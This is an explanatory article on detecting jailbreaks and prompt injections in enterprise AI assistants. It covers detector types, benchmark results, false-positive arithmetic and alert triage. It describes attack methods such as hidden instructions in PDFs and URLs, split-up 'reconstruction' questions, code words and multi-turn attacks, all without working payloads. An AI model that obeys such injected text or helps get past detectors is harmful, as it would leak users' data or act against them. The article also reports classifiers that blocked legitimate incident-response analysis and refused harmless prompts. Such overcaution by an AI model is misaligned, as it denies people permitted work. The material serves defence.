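# Jailbreak detection within a generative AI security programme: its place beside access control, data governance and adversarial testing

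## The four parts of a generative AI security programme

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other content in response to a prompt. Many of the systems that organisations use are built on large language models (LLMs), which generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a passage. An organisation might want a model to answer questions about its products but refuse to write malware, or to read a customer's file without sharing it with strangers. A guardrail is any measure meant to keep a model's inputs, outputs or actions within such limits, whether the developer trained it into the model or someone added it around the model later.

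Jailbreak detection means trying to spot people getting past an AI system's guardrails. Group-IB, a security company that sells testing and monitoring for AI systems, describes detection as part of a wider programme that also includes access control, data governance and adversarial testing. *Enterprise-grade security and governance for generative AI applications*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists the same four parts alongside logging, monitoring and compliance measures.

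Jailbreak detection estimates whether an attack is under way. Access control limits what a model can do, data governance limits what it can reveal or take in, and adversarial testing measures how well the other three work. A programme needs all four mostly because of how a model receives its input.

### What reaches the model

Consider a company that gives its sales staff an assistant built on an LLM. The assistant reads the emails and documents that customers send in, queries the company's customer records, and can send mail. It is an agent, meaning a model that can call tools such as email, databases or code execution, and so act as well as answer. When a sales representative types a question, the model receives a good deal more than the question. The application around the model assembles a prompt from several sources:

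- The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions on what the assistant is for and how it should behave.
- The representative's own text.
- Retrieved documents. Retrieval means fetching documents from a store and placing them in the prompt so that the model can answer from them.
- Tool results, such as a customer record that a database query returned. An agent works in a loop, as NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes it: software runs the tool that the model's output called for, then puts the result into the next prompt.

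The company controls the system prompt and employs the representative, but anyone who can email the company can write text that ends up in the prompt.

Software splits all of this into tokens, small pieces of text often a few letters long, and the model processes them as one continuous sequence. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that developers use tags to label each stretch of text with a role, such as system, user or tool, and that each role has a rank. The system prompt takes priority over the user's messages, and the model should treat a tool result as information, not as an instruction. The model follows these ranks only as far as it has been trained to, and models do not track them reliably. The paper cites studies in which researchers moved instructions from one role to another and often got the same output.

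Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by keeping the command separate from the user's input, so the database never interprets the input as a command. NIST compares the two attacks because data and instructions share a channel in both. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, accepts the resemblance but calls the comparison dangerous because it encourages engineers to expect a similar fix. An LLM does not distinguish data from instructions internally; it only predicts the next token. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

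### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, a user tries to make a model do something forbidden by its developer or by the company that runs the assistant. For example, a sales representative might tell the assistant to play a character who has no rules, then ask it for a colleague's commission or for help faking an invoice.

A prompt injection is untrusted text that a model treats as an instruction. It is indirect when it arrives in a document, email or web page rather than from the user. David C describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it for interview. Group-IB describes a sales assistant, much like the one above, that reads a prospect's PDF containing hidden commands to forward customer records. The representative who asked for a summary of the PDF is not at fault and may not notice the attack. As NIST points out, a third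 party carries out an indirect injection, and it often harms the user. Microsoft (2025) says the possible damage ranges from leaking the user's data to taking actions with the user's credentials.

Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap. A user can type text that overrides the system prompt, which NIST calls direct prompt injection, and a malicious document can contain the same role-play tricks a jailbreaking user would type. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) treats jailbreaking as sometimes a kind of prompt injection and sometimes the goal of one.

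Who is attacking whom matters a great deal when a company chooses defences. The company can suspend an abusive user's account, but it cannot do that to a stranger who emailed a PDF. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang match types of attacker to relevant defences, and the two lists that apply here have almost nothing in common. Against a user who types hostile prompts, they list refusal training, rate limits, output filtering, abuse monitoring and detectors. Against someone who controls outside content, they list labels recording where a text came from, lists of approved sources, isolation of untrusted text, filtering of retrieved documents, and least privilege, which means giving a user, program or agent only the permissions its task needs.

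In everyday usage, people ignore most of these distinctions. Willison (2024), a software developer who blogs about LLMs, complained of seeing people write "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Products and guides often group both under "jailbreaking" instead. Group-IB counts prompt injection among the things that jailbreak detection looks for, and Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes a single filter for both. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* separates user prompts from documents, although the shield for user prompts used to be called "Jailbreak risk detection".

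A buyer should therefore ask which text a product scans. A detector that scores only what the user types will miss a prompt injection in a hostile PDF. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first in the 2026 list of risks from the security foundation OWASP, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

### What each control does

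**Detection.** A detector is a program, usually a classifier, that scores prompts, outputs or whole exchanges for signs of a jailbreak or prompt injection. Google's Model Armor, a typical detector, inspects the prompt before the model receives it and the response before the user does. The customer sets the confidence level at which it flags something. The score is an estimate, so a detector will miss some attacks and flag some innocent messages. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that a detector flags, so 20 flags on 1,000 harmless customer emails is a rate of 2%.

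**Access control** determines which records the assistant can open, which tools it can call and whom it can write to. Much of it consists of deterministic controls, which are rules that ordinary software enforces outside the model, with the same result whatever the prompt contains. If the mail tool accepts only addresses already on a customer's account, an injected instruction to send records to another address fails even if every detector misses it. Such a rule matters because an LLM with tools is what David C calls an "inherently confusable deputy", a trusted component whose authority an attacker can misuse. However, access control does not prevent harm that its permissions allow, such as the assistant quoting a customer the wrong price.

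**Data governance.** Data governance means knowing what data the organisation holds and deciding who and what may use it, for what purpose and for how long. If nobody ever connects the payroll files to the assistant, no prompt can extract them from it. Data governance also includes deciding what may come in, such as whether a document from an unknown sender may enter the store that the assistant searches. It overlaps with access control, since somebody has to decide that sales staff may not see payroll before software can enforce that rule. But it applies even to data that permissions do not cover. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that access rules on retrieval will not protect a secret that a developer has written into the system prompt.

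**Adversarial testing**, also called red teaming, means attacking one's own system, by hand or automatically, to find and measure weaknesses. It shows how the other controls perform but blocks nothing by itself, so the company has to act on the results.

### Who runs which control

Often one firm trains a model and another deploys it. The model provider trains the model to refuse certain requests and to prioritise instructions according to the role that gives them, and it can test the model before release. The deploying organisation writes the system prompt, connects the data and tools, and decides who may log in.

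Microsoft explains that, for AI services in general, the division of security responsibilities between provider and customer depends on what the customer buys. With a finished product such as Copilot, the customer still manages how people use the service and secures its input and output data, according to a Microsoft e-book. With a platform such as Azure AI, Microsoft operates and secures the platform and shares responsibility with the customer for the model's design, tuning and integration. A customer that builds its own model on rented infrastructure is responsible for the model, the data and the applications. In all three cases, the customer remains responsible for identity, access and internal rules on the use of AI.

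The sales assistant is a platform case, an application that a company has built on somebody else's model. For companies in that position ISACA, a professional association for IT governance, has a fairly long list of duties: securing the application, managing user access, protecting customer data, filtering content, monitoring usage and keeping audit logs. In practice the work divides roughly like this:

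| Control | Model provider | Deploying organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | May offer detectors and watch its own service for abuse | Chooses which text to scan, sets the threshold, deals with alerts |
| Access control | Controls accounts and keys for the model service | Sets permissions for staff, for the assistant and for each tool |
| Data governance | Answers for the training data | Answers for documents, customer records, system prompts and logs |
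| Adversarial testing | Tests the model | Tests the finished application |

"Provider" can refer to more than one company. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) treats supplying a model, serving it to users and running the platform as separate roles.

The deploying organisation cannot leave testing to the provider, because the provider has never seen the finished application. NIST warns that connecting a model to a particular application can create new ways to attack it and expose the application's data. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also observe that a jailbreak that only extracts forbidden text from a chatbot without tools can become a command to read, write, send or execute in a connected agent.

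### One request through the sales assistant

A customer has emailed a PDF listing the quantities it wants to order. The sales representative asks the assistant to summarise the PDF, look up the customer's current discount and send a reply. The request involves no attack. In a company with all four controls, it might proceed as follows.

1. The representative signs in. Access control starts here: the company's identity system establishes who she is, and the assistant works with her permissions and no wider ones.
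2. The application adds the system prompt to her request, and a detector scores what she typed. The score is low and the request goes through. Had the detector flagged it wrongly, she would have had to rephrase it or do the job by hand.
3. The application fetches the PDF and the customer's recent emails. Data governance did its work earlier, when the company decided which stores the assistant may search and which outside documents may enter them. A detector can score the PDF as well, provided that the company has set it up to read documents.
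4. The model's output calls for the customer's record. Software outside the model checks the call against the permissions and returns that one record, not the whole customer table. The record goes into the prompt as more text.
5. The model drafts the reply, and a detector scans the draft before it goes any further. A data filter may also look for things that should never leave the company, such as account numbers.
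6. The model's output calls the mail tool. An access rule checks that the recipient's address is on the customer's account, and the company may also require the representative to approve the message. The software sends it and logs the exchange.

Adversarial testing takes place outside these steps, before the assistant goes live and again when the model or its tools change. Testers run the same request with a hostile PDF in place of the ordinary one and record which attacks succeed. They report the result as an attack success rate, the share of an attacker's goals achieved under stated conditions, including the number of tries allowed. If 12 out of 100 hostile PDFs cause the assistant to send a customer record to an outsider, with one try each, the rate is 12%. With ten tries each, it would probably be higher.

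## How jailbreak detectors work and how much they catch

A detector with a lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless messages, so a catch rate is hard to interpret without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. The catch rate also depends on the attacks used to test the detector and how much of the conversation it received.

### Where a detector can sit

The obvious place for a detector is in front of the model, where it can reject a prompt before the model spends computing time on it. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and test of jailbreak guardrails, found that most detectors in this position added almost no delay. Some shortened the average response time, because the model doesn't generate an answer to a blocked prompt. But the detector has to judge a request without knowing what the model will do with it. An attacker can break a forbidden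 question into harmless-looking pieces, scatter them through a long file of code and ask the model to put them back together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) call this a reconstruction attack.

Retrieved documents, emails and web pages need scanning too, but a detector built to spot jailbreaks may miss the attacks they contain. A hidden line that tells the sales assistant to forward customer records mentions no weapon, drug or crime. Wang and colleagues tested LLM-based guardrails on 203 prompt injections. The injections did not hijack the guardrails, but the guardrails caught only a modest share of them. Products differ a good deal in how well they detect injections. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 detectors from 17 developers and found that two specialised detectors led on prompt injection,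 while general-purpose LLMs did better on jailbreaks.

A detector can also sit behind the model and score the reply. Chat applications usually show a reply as the model writes it, so waiting to score the finished reply would delay it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), also from Anthropic, describes an output classifier that updates its score after every token and cuts the reply off once the score passes a threshold. The wording of the user's request doesn't affect such a detector directly, but the wording of the reply does. If the user has told the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", the reply alone may look like a recipe. The software around the detector also has to work. During the paper's tests, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply.

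Scoring the prompt and the reply together solves part of this, because the code words are defined in the prompt. It also reduces false alarms. Wang and colleagues tested the guard model WildGuard on harmless prompts that sound harmful. It flagged more than 10% of them when given only the prompt, and fewer than 5% when given the reply as well.

With an agent, a detector can also score each tool call before the software runs it, and each result before it goes back into the prompt. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, warn that checking every step with a second LLM is often too slow and expensive to be practical. Malicious calls can also be hard to recognise. The sales assistant's job includes emailing customer records, so a malicious call may differ from a legitimate one only in the recipient's address.

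### Four kinds of detector

The simplest detectors are pattern rules, such as lists of forbidden words or typical jailbreak phrases. They are fast, and anyone can see why a rule fired, but an attacker can get past them by rewording the prompt. A perplexity filter is a little more general. It flags text with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model predicts poorly, such as the near-gibberish strings that some automated attacks add to a prompt. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a perplexity filter let through 62% of the prompts from one attack of this kind and every prompt from the other eight attacks, which used readable text.

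A small trained classifier learns from labelled examples of attacks and ordinary messages. One version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 has 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), while an LLM has billions. Small classifiers can run without specialised chips. *GuardNet* (2026) describes one that takes about 50 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. It was roughly 400 times faster than the LLMs it was compared with on the same hardware, but less accurate. GuardNet also cannot generate text, so an instruction hidden in the material it scans has fewer ways to affect it.

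The third option is to use an LLM as a judge, by giving it a written policy and asking whether a message breaks it. The judge can be a general-purpose model or one trained for safety work. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) compared several. A judge built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite caught 87% of the attacks, and 82% of its alarms were correct. A specialised safety model, gpt-oss-safeguard, caught 74%, and 89% of its alarms were correct. Small classifiers did very badly on the same test.

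Whether the extra accuracy of a general-purpose LLM is worth the price depends on the task. On jailbreaks, Waibl and colleagues found that general-purpose LLMs had a higher median detection rate than specialised detectors on three of four datasets, and fewer false positives. They were also slower, and the closed frontier models cost ten to a hundred times as much. On openly harmful requests that used no jailbreak, the best specialised detectors matched the best LLMs at 93% to 96% detection, and the specialised group ran about five times faster. The benchmark leaves out prompts that an attacker has optimised against a particular model, so it provides little evidence of how well either type would detect a determined attacker.

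Probes are the fourth kind of detector. As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses those numbers to estimate whether something harmful is going on. Because the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports better performance than LLM classifiers at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to an LLM reduced errors below the level of either method alone, though the error bars were wide.

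Alfano and colleagues, at the AI developer Reflection AI, built a probe to catch people using an agent for cyberattacks. They split records of agent activity into chunks, each a single request, action or explanation, and had an LLM label each chunk as harmful or not. With a threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless records, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for an LLM that read the text. The probe slowed the model's output by 0.6% when run on one additional graphics processor.

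The probe was trained on labels made by the same procedure as the test labels, which may have helped it. In a replay of recorded attacks, it cut the attacks' estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. An attack counted as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point before the response ended, by which time some harmful text might already have appeared.

Only someone with access to a model's internals can build a probe. A company that rents a model over the internet has to rely on whatever probes its provider runs, but it can add the other three kinds of detector itself.

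### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's detectors are a useful case because the company has published comparable tests of several versions. They guard only against attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so they would not stop a sales representative from talking the assistant into revealing a colleague's commission.

The name comes from the "constitution" that Sharma and colleagues wrote to train the first version, a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They had an LLM generate thousands of examples of each, then translated and paraphrased the examples and wrapped them in known jailbreaks so that the classifiers would learn to recognise disguised content. One classifier scored the prompt and another the reply. In an automated test, the guarded model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone.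 The classifiers required 23.7% more computation and led to the refusal of an extra 0.38% of production traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues later attacked that design. Reconstruction attacks got past the input classifier, and coded replies got past the output classifier. Both methods also made the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The gap was worrying because it suggested that somebody could find an attack that reduced the model's performance even less.

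An exchange classifier scores the prompt first, then keeps scoring the reply alongside the prompt. This helps it detect a forbidden question that has been split into pieces, because the pieces usually come back together in the reply. It also helps with code words, which are easier to interpret next to the instructions that defined them. The exchange classifier was more robust than the old pair of classifiers but cost 50% more to run.

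Putting a smaller classifier in front of the larger one reduced the compute needed. The smaller classifier scored all traffic and passed on about 10% of it. It could flag traffic more readily because a flag led to a second check rather than a refusal. It still accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute because it ran on everything. The final version replaced it with a probe.

The probe's basic formula is short:

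p = σ(W · ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations from every layer of the model at the current token. W is a list of weights, one for each activation, that the probe learns in training. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, b. The sigmoid function, σ, converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a total of 3 gives about 0.95, and a total of −3 gives about 0.05.

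Two changes to the training made a large difference. The first averaged the totals over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token could not trigger a flag. The second was needed because the labels described whole exchanges, while the probe had to score every token. If two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most weight to the tokens that the probe already scored as harmful, which let it treat the opening as harmless and react when the harm appeared.

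For example, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe did almost as well as the larger classifier, although it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

The probe and the classifier also tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than combining two classifiers. In the final system, the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic. For those exchanges, the system adds 0.55 times the probe's pre-sigmoid score to 0.45 times the classifier's.

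Anthropic paid outsiders to attack each version, with rewards of up to $35,000. Participants had eight forbidden questions and looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would work on all of them. Cunningham and colleagues counted a high-risk flaw whenever an attack got the model to answer more than five of the eight in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | High-risk flaws found | Attack queries | Flaws per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused | Computing cost (first row = 100) |
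|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then large one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The drop in cost is the clearest result. The security ranking is less certain because the counts are so small that one more flaw in the final version would have doubled its flaw rate. The questions, the rewards and the guarded model also changed between rounds.

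Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. That is encouraging, but paid participants had not found one for the two-classifier cascade in the third row either, and experts outside the bounty programme later found one using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The final version flagged 0.05% of a month's production traffic, which Cunningham and colleagues compare with the 0.38% refusal rate in the 2025 paper. Most of that improvement cannot have come from the new design, because their own rebuild of the old design refused only 0.073%. The 0.05% is also not a false-positive rate, since some of the flagged exchanges may have been real attacks.

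### Combining off-the-shelf detectors

Most companies will choose from detectors that others have built, and they can run more than one. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested which combinations are worth having. It began with 19 attacks and 15 defences. Some defences screen the prompt, some add protective wording to it, and some screen the finished exchange. Each attack had a fixed number of tries at 100 forbidden goals, and a goal counted as broken if any try succeeded.

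The main comparison covers five effective attacks and two older models that were easy to break, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. The percentages below are average reductions in attack success across the five attacks.

Among single detectors on the prompt, the perplexity filter achieved a 19% reduction, Prompt Guard 2 54%, gpt-oss-safeguard 70% and WildGuard 80%. Running the last three together and rejecting a prompt if any of them flagged it raised the reduction to 94%. Adding protective wording did much less, and the best single method of that kind, reminding the model to behave responsibly, achieved 18%.

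The combinations worked because the detectors missed different attacks. Prompt Guard 2 stopped every attack that used a fixed template to forbid the model from refusing, but it did little to stop prompts that another LLM had rewritten to disguise the request. On Vicuna, these rewritten prompts achieved 94% of the attacker's goals against Prompt Guard 2 alone, 62% against gpt-oss-safeguard alone and 60% against WildGuard alone. Using all three detectors together reduced this to 16%.

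Each extra detector also adds false alarms. Adding the perplexity filter as a fourth detector raised the average reduction only from 94.2% to 95.4%, while the loss of answer quality grew from 9.9% to 11.5%. Quality is measured by how often an LLM judge preferred the system's answers to a reference model's on ordinary requests, so a needless refusal lowers the score.

Luo and Han recommend three combinations, depending on what matters most:

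| Priority | On the prompt | On the exchange | Cut in attack success | Change in answer quality | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Prompt Guard 2, gpt-oss-safeguard, plus the reminder | Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, GuardReasoner | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 seconds |
| Answer quality | Prompt Guard 2, gpt-oss-safeguard | Llama Guard 3, WildGuard | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 seconds |
| Low memory use | Prompt Guard 2, WildGuard | None | 86.7% | −9.6% | None (−0.02 seconds) |

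The lightest combination lowers answer quality the most, probably because of WildGuard, which reduced quality by 9.6% when it checked prompts alone and by 6.8% when it also had the reply. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that WildGuard raises fewer false alarms when it has the whole exchange.

The three combinations also cut attack success on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, by 85% to 100%. Luo and Han gave these systems 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about a fictional character's credit card. The low-memory combination refused 1.2% of them, and the other two refused between 7.2% and 8%. Without detectors, the models refused none.

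An average reduction in attack success can hide an attack that still works often. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the low-memory combination achieved an average reduction of 84.8%, but prompts rewritten by an LLM still succeeded on 57% of the goals. The average can also make a small gain look large, because each attack's percentage reduction has the same weight. On GPT-5.4-mini, one attack initially worked on only 2% of goals, so a fall to 0.5% counts as a 75% reduction.

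These tests cover only a user who types a single hostile message, with no long conversations, poisoned documents or tool calls. Luo and Han chose attacks that succeeded against undefended models, so nobody had designed them to beat these detectors. An adaptive attacker, who studies a defence and changes the attack to defeat it, would probably do better. The results provide little evidence about the strongest models, which Luo and Han left out partly because the attacks hardly ever worked on them in trial runs.

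### Longer conversations, speed and false alarms

Wang and colleagues included attacks that unfold over several messages, and their results are much less reassuring. They tested 13 guardrail set-ups against nine attacks on Meta's Llama 3 8B. Without a guardrail, the attacks succeeded 23.7% of the time on average. The best set-up used GuardReasoner, an LLM that reasons step by step before giving a verdict, to check the prompt, and it reduced the success rate only to 13.5%. SmoothLLM, which scrambles some of the characters in a prompt to disrupt an attack, raised the rate to 30.3%.

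One attack, X-Teaming, explains much of the guardrails' poor results. It uses several AI agents to plan a conversation together and adjust it as the model responds. It succeeded 91% of the time against the unguarded model and at least 85% of the time against all but one of the guardrails. Against the exception, Gradient Cuff, which uses the model's internal calculations, it still succeeded 64% of the time. Checking prompts with WildGuard cut the average success rate of the other eight attacks from about 15% to 4%, but did not reduce that of X-Teaming, which succeeded 96% of the time.

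Giving the detector more context did not solve this. The versions of Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner that checked the reply along with the prompt all let X-Teaming attacks through at least 95% of the time. Each step in such a conversation can look reasonable, and the attacker sees which steps work.

Wang and colleagues also compared the guardrails on efficiency and on utility, meaning how little they interfere with harmless users. Most guardrails added no more than half a second of delay. GuardReasoner, when applied to the prompt, gave the best protection but was among the slowest and used the most memory. False alarms varied widely. One version of SelfDefend, an LLM judge that looks for harmful passages in the prompt, flagged 22.1% of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

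The combined score gave equal weight to five measures: attack success, the share of attacks the guardrail let through, delay, memory use and false positives. Prompt Guard came first, even though about 60% of attacks got past it, because it was fast, used little memory and rarely flagged harmless prompts. GuardReasoner applied to the prompt came last, despite having the lowest attack success rate.

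A ranking like that is useful only to a company that weights the criteria the same way. Waibl and colleagues keep detection, false positives, delay and cost separate for this reason. The operator of a public chatbot with millions of users might well choose the small, fast detector. The sales assistant drafts emails that a person may read before they go out, so two seconds of delay would hardly matter, and a slower detector that catches more attacks could be the better choice.

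## False alarms, thresholds and responding to an alert

The simplest way to act on a detector's score is to block every exchange that reaches a single threshold. Choosing that threshold well is hard because attacks are usually rare, so even a very low false-positive rate produces many false alarms.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a service handles 100,000 exchanges a day, 20 of them are attacks, and its detector catches 90% of attacks. These inputs are illustrative, and few organisations know how many attacks they really receive. The detector catches 18 attacks. If it also flags 0.05% of the 99,980 harmless exchanges, about 50 false alarms join them, so 18 of 68 alerts are real, or 26%. The general formula is:

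share of alerts that are real = attacks caught ÷ (attacks caught + false alarms)

The table shows the same service at higher false-positive rates, with the staff time needed if each alert took five minutes to review.

| False-positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Alerts that are real | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 18 | 50 | 26% | 6 hours |
| 0.38% | 18 | 380 | 4.5% | 33 hours |
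| 1% | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% | 85 hours |

The table keeps the catch rate fixed, but moving a threshold changes both the catch rate and the false-positive rate. Suppose a lower threshold raises the catch rate from 90% to 95% and the false-positive rate from 0.05% to 1%. Each day, the service catches one more attack and gets 950 more false alarms. If a higher threshold cuts the catch rate to 60% and the false-positive rate to 0.01%, 12 of the 22 daily alerts are real, but eight attacks a day get through instead of two.

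The share of alerts that are real depends as much on the number of attacks as on the detector. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, 78% of alerts would be real with 200 attacks a day, but only about 3% with two attacks a day. A vendor's test set usually contains a far higher proportion of attacks than ordinary traffic does, so the share of real alerts in a test is a poor guide to the share in production.

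The chance that a user meets a false alarm grows with the length of the session. At a rate of 0.05% per exchange, a harmless session of 20 exchanges has about a 1% chance of at least one false alarm, if the alarms are independent. At 1% per exchange, the chance is 18%. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* cites Anthropic's figure that the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model switched users to another model in under 5% of sessions. That figure counts sessions, so it can't be compared with a rate per exchange, and it may include requests that were dangerous.

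Anthropic says it sets its classifiers' thresholds to block a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests so that it can be surer of catching the harmful ones. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. For Fable 5.1, it again chose a wider margin because the model was more capable at cyberattacks, and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless work.

A false block can hinder the response to an attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a break-in at the company, which hosts AI models and datasets, by an autonomous AI agent system. The responders wanted to use LLMs to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, but the commercial models they tried first blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The team instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines,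 and the company now advises others to have such a model ready before an incident.

### What to do with a flag

If only a quarter of alerts are real, a company that suspends an account at every alert will mostly suspend innocent people. It can match the response to the strength of the evidence and the harm at stake:

- **Log** the exchange and let it continue. This suits weak signals, and it suits any new detector until the company has measured the false-positive rate on its own traffic.
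- **Warn** the user. This helps staff who may not know a rule, and it helps a sales representative whose customer's PDF contains hidden instructions. It also tells a deliberate attacker that the last attempt was noticeable.
- **Escalate** to a stronger check, as in the cascades that Cunningham and colleagues tested. This is right for uncertain scores when a short delay is tolerable. In the 0.38% example, a second check that kept 95% of the real attacks and cleared 90% of the false alarms would leave 17 attacks among 55 alerts, or 31%.
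- **Block** the reply or tool call. This is right when the score is high, or when the harm would be hard to undo, such as an email to an outsider. Blocking one tool call often does the job without ending the conversation.
- **Reduce the session's permissions.** After a detector flags a PDF, the assistant could still summarise it but lose the mail tool, or need the representative's approval to use it. The user can keep working, and a missed instruction can do less.
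- **Suspend the account.** This needs repeated evidence that a person has reviewed, or signs that somebody has stolen the account. It is the wrong answer to an indirect injection, since the account belongs to the victim. The company should quarantine the document and block its sender.

Model providers also send some flagged requests to a less capable model, a response between escalating and blocking. When a biology classifier fires on Fable 5, Anthropic sends the request to Opus 5, which can give an attacker less help. OpenAI also reroutes requests in Codex, its coding agent. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI first reroutes only the flagged request, but after repeated flags it reroutes everything from the account until the user goes through a verification programme or the restriction lifts. Vaughan adds that legitimate development work often triggers the classifier.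 OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says users see a notice when rerouting happens and can report mistakes. For the programming interface that other companies build on, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes temporary limits on access while OpenAI reviews suspicious activity.

Rerouting to a weaker model makes a false alarm less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer. It works when the harm requires a very capable model, as designing a weapon might. It would do little for the sales assistant, since even a weak model can email a customer record to the wrong person. Reducing the assistant's permissions is a better intermediate response in that case.

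### Watching the whole session

David C expects attackers to need to refine a prompt injection before it works, so failed calls to tools or other software could reveal an attack early. Repeated requests could also reveal one, such as when a user asks for a colleague's commission in six different ways, even if each version scores below the threshold.

One simple way to use that trail is to keep a running total for each session:

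new total = 0.8 × old total + latest score

Suppose the application blocks any message that scores 0.8 or more and raises an alert when a session's running total passes 1.2. The total keeps 80% of its value each time a new score is added. Five rephrasings of a request, each scoring 0.4, bring the total to 0.4, 0.72, 0.98, 1.18 and 1.34, so the fifth triggers an alert although no single message would have. In an ordinary session, where messages score about 0.05, the total stays near 0.25, and the effect of a single odd message that scores 0.6 soon fades. The application can also add a fixed amount to the total for each tool call that an access rule refuses.

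OpenAI already bases some of its extra checks on an account's recent activity as well as the current request. According to the trade publication TechInformed, a Microsoft playbook for investigators suggests the cruder measure of checking any user who has more than 50 interactions with Copilot in an hour, although heavy users and automated workflows can reach that number too.

Session monitoring can also raise false alarms. When the detector wrongly blocks an honest user's request, the user will probably rephrase it, and the repeated attempts can look like persistent probing. Expired passwords and ordinary bugs also cause failed tool calls. A reviewer should check whether the first flag was correct before restricting anyone.

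A running total also misses attacks whose individual steps all look harmless, such as the planned conversations that got past most of the guardrails in Wang and colleagues' tests. With an indirect injection, the attacker is not in the session, and the attacker's rephrased attempts arrive as slightly different emails or PDFs from outside the company, perhaps opened by several employees. To see the pattern, the company has to group flags by sender and document as well as by user.

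### Which alert to open first

In guidance on jailbreaks, Microsoft (2024) argued that a jailbreak's severity should depend only on its consequences. Harmful text that only one user sees is a limited incident, while a jailbreak that triggers automated actions or reaches other people is more serious.

A scenario from Microsoft (2026) shows why the technique is a poor guide to how much harm an attack can do. A finance analyst clicks a link to a news article and asks an AI tool to summarise it. The attacker has added an instruction to the end of the web address, after a # sign, and browsers don't send that part of the address to the website. The tool copies the whole address into its prompt, and the analyst gets a slanted summary. Because the tool cannot send email or run code, the only further risk is that somebody makes a bad decision based on the summary. The same hidden instruction in the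 sales assistant's prompt could make the assistant send out customer records.

Microsoft still applies the principle when it rates vulnerabilities. Its current classification for AI systems rates a prompt injection as critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something first, the rating drops to important. Microsoft doesn't rate the severity of harmful content and decides only whether to investigate it. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* likewise ties severity to who is affected, how, and in what field, so wrong medical guidance is rated more severe than wrong trivia.

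Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* lists the alerts that the company's cloud security product can raise, each with a fixed severity. A jailbreak attempt is rated "Medium" whether or not the filter blocked it, and instructions hidden in invisible characters are rated "High". An unusual tool call by an application is rated only "Low", although for an agent it may be the first sign of actual damage.

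The difference is partly unavoidable, since software has to label an alert before anyone knows the consequences. But a company that reviews alerts in the order of those labels will reach a blocked role-play prompt before a strange call to the mail tool. It can correct this by raising the priority of any alert from a session that opened sensitive records or called a tool that changes or sends something.

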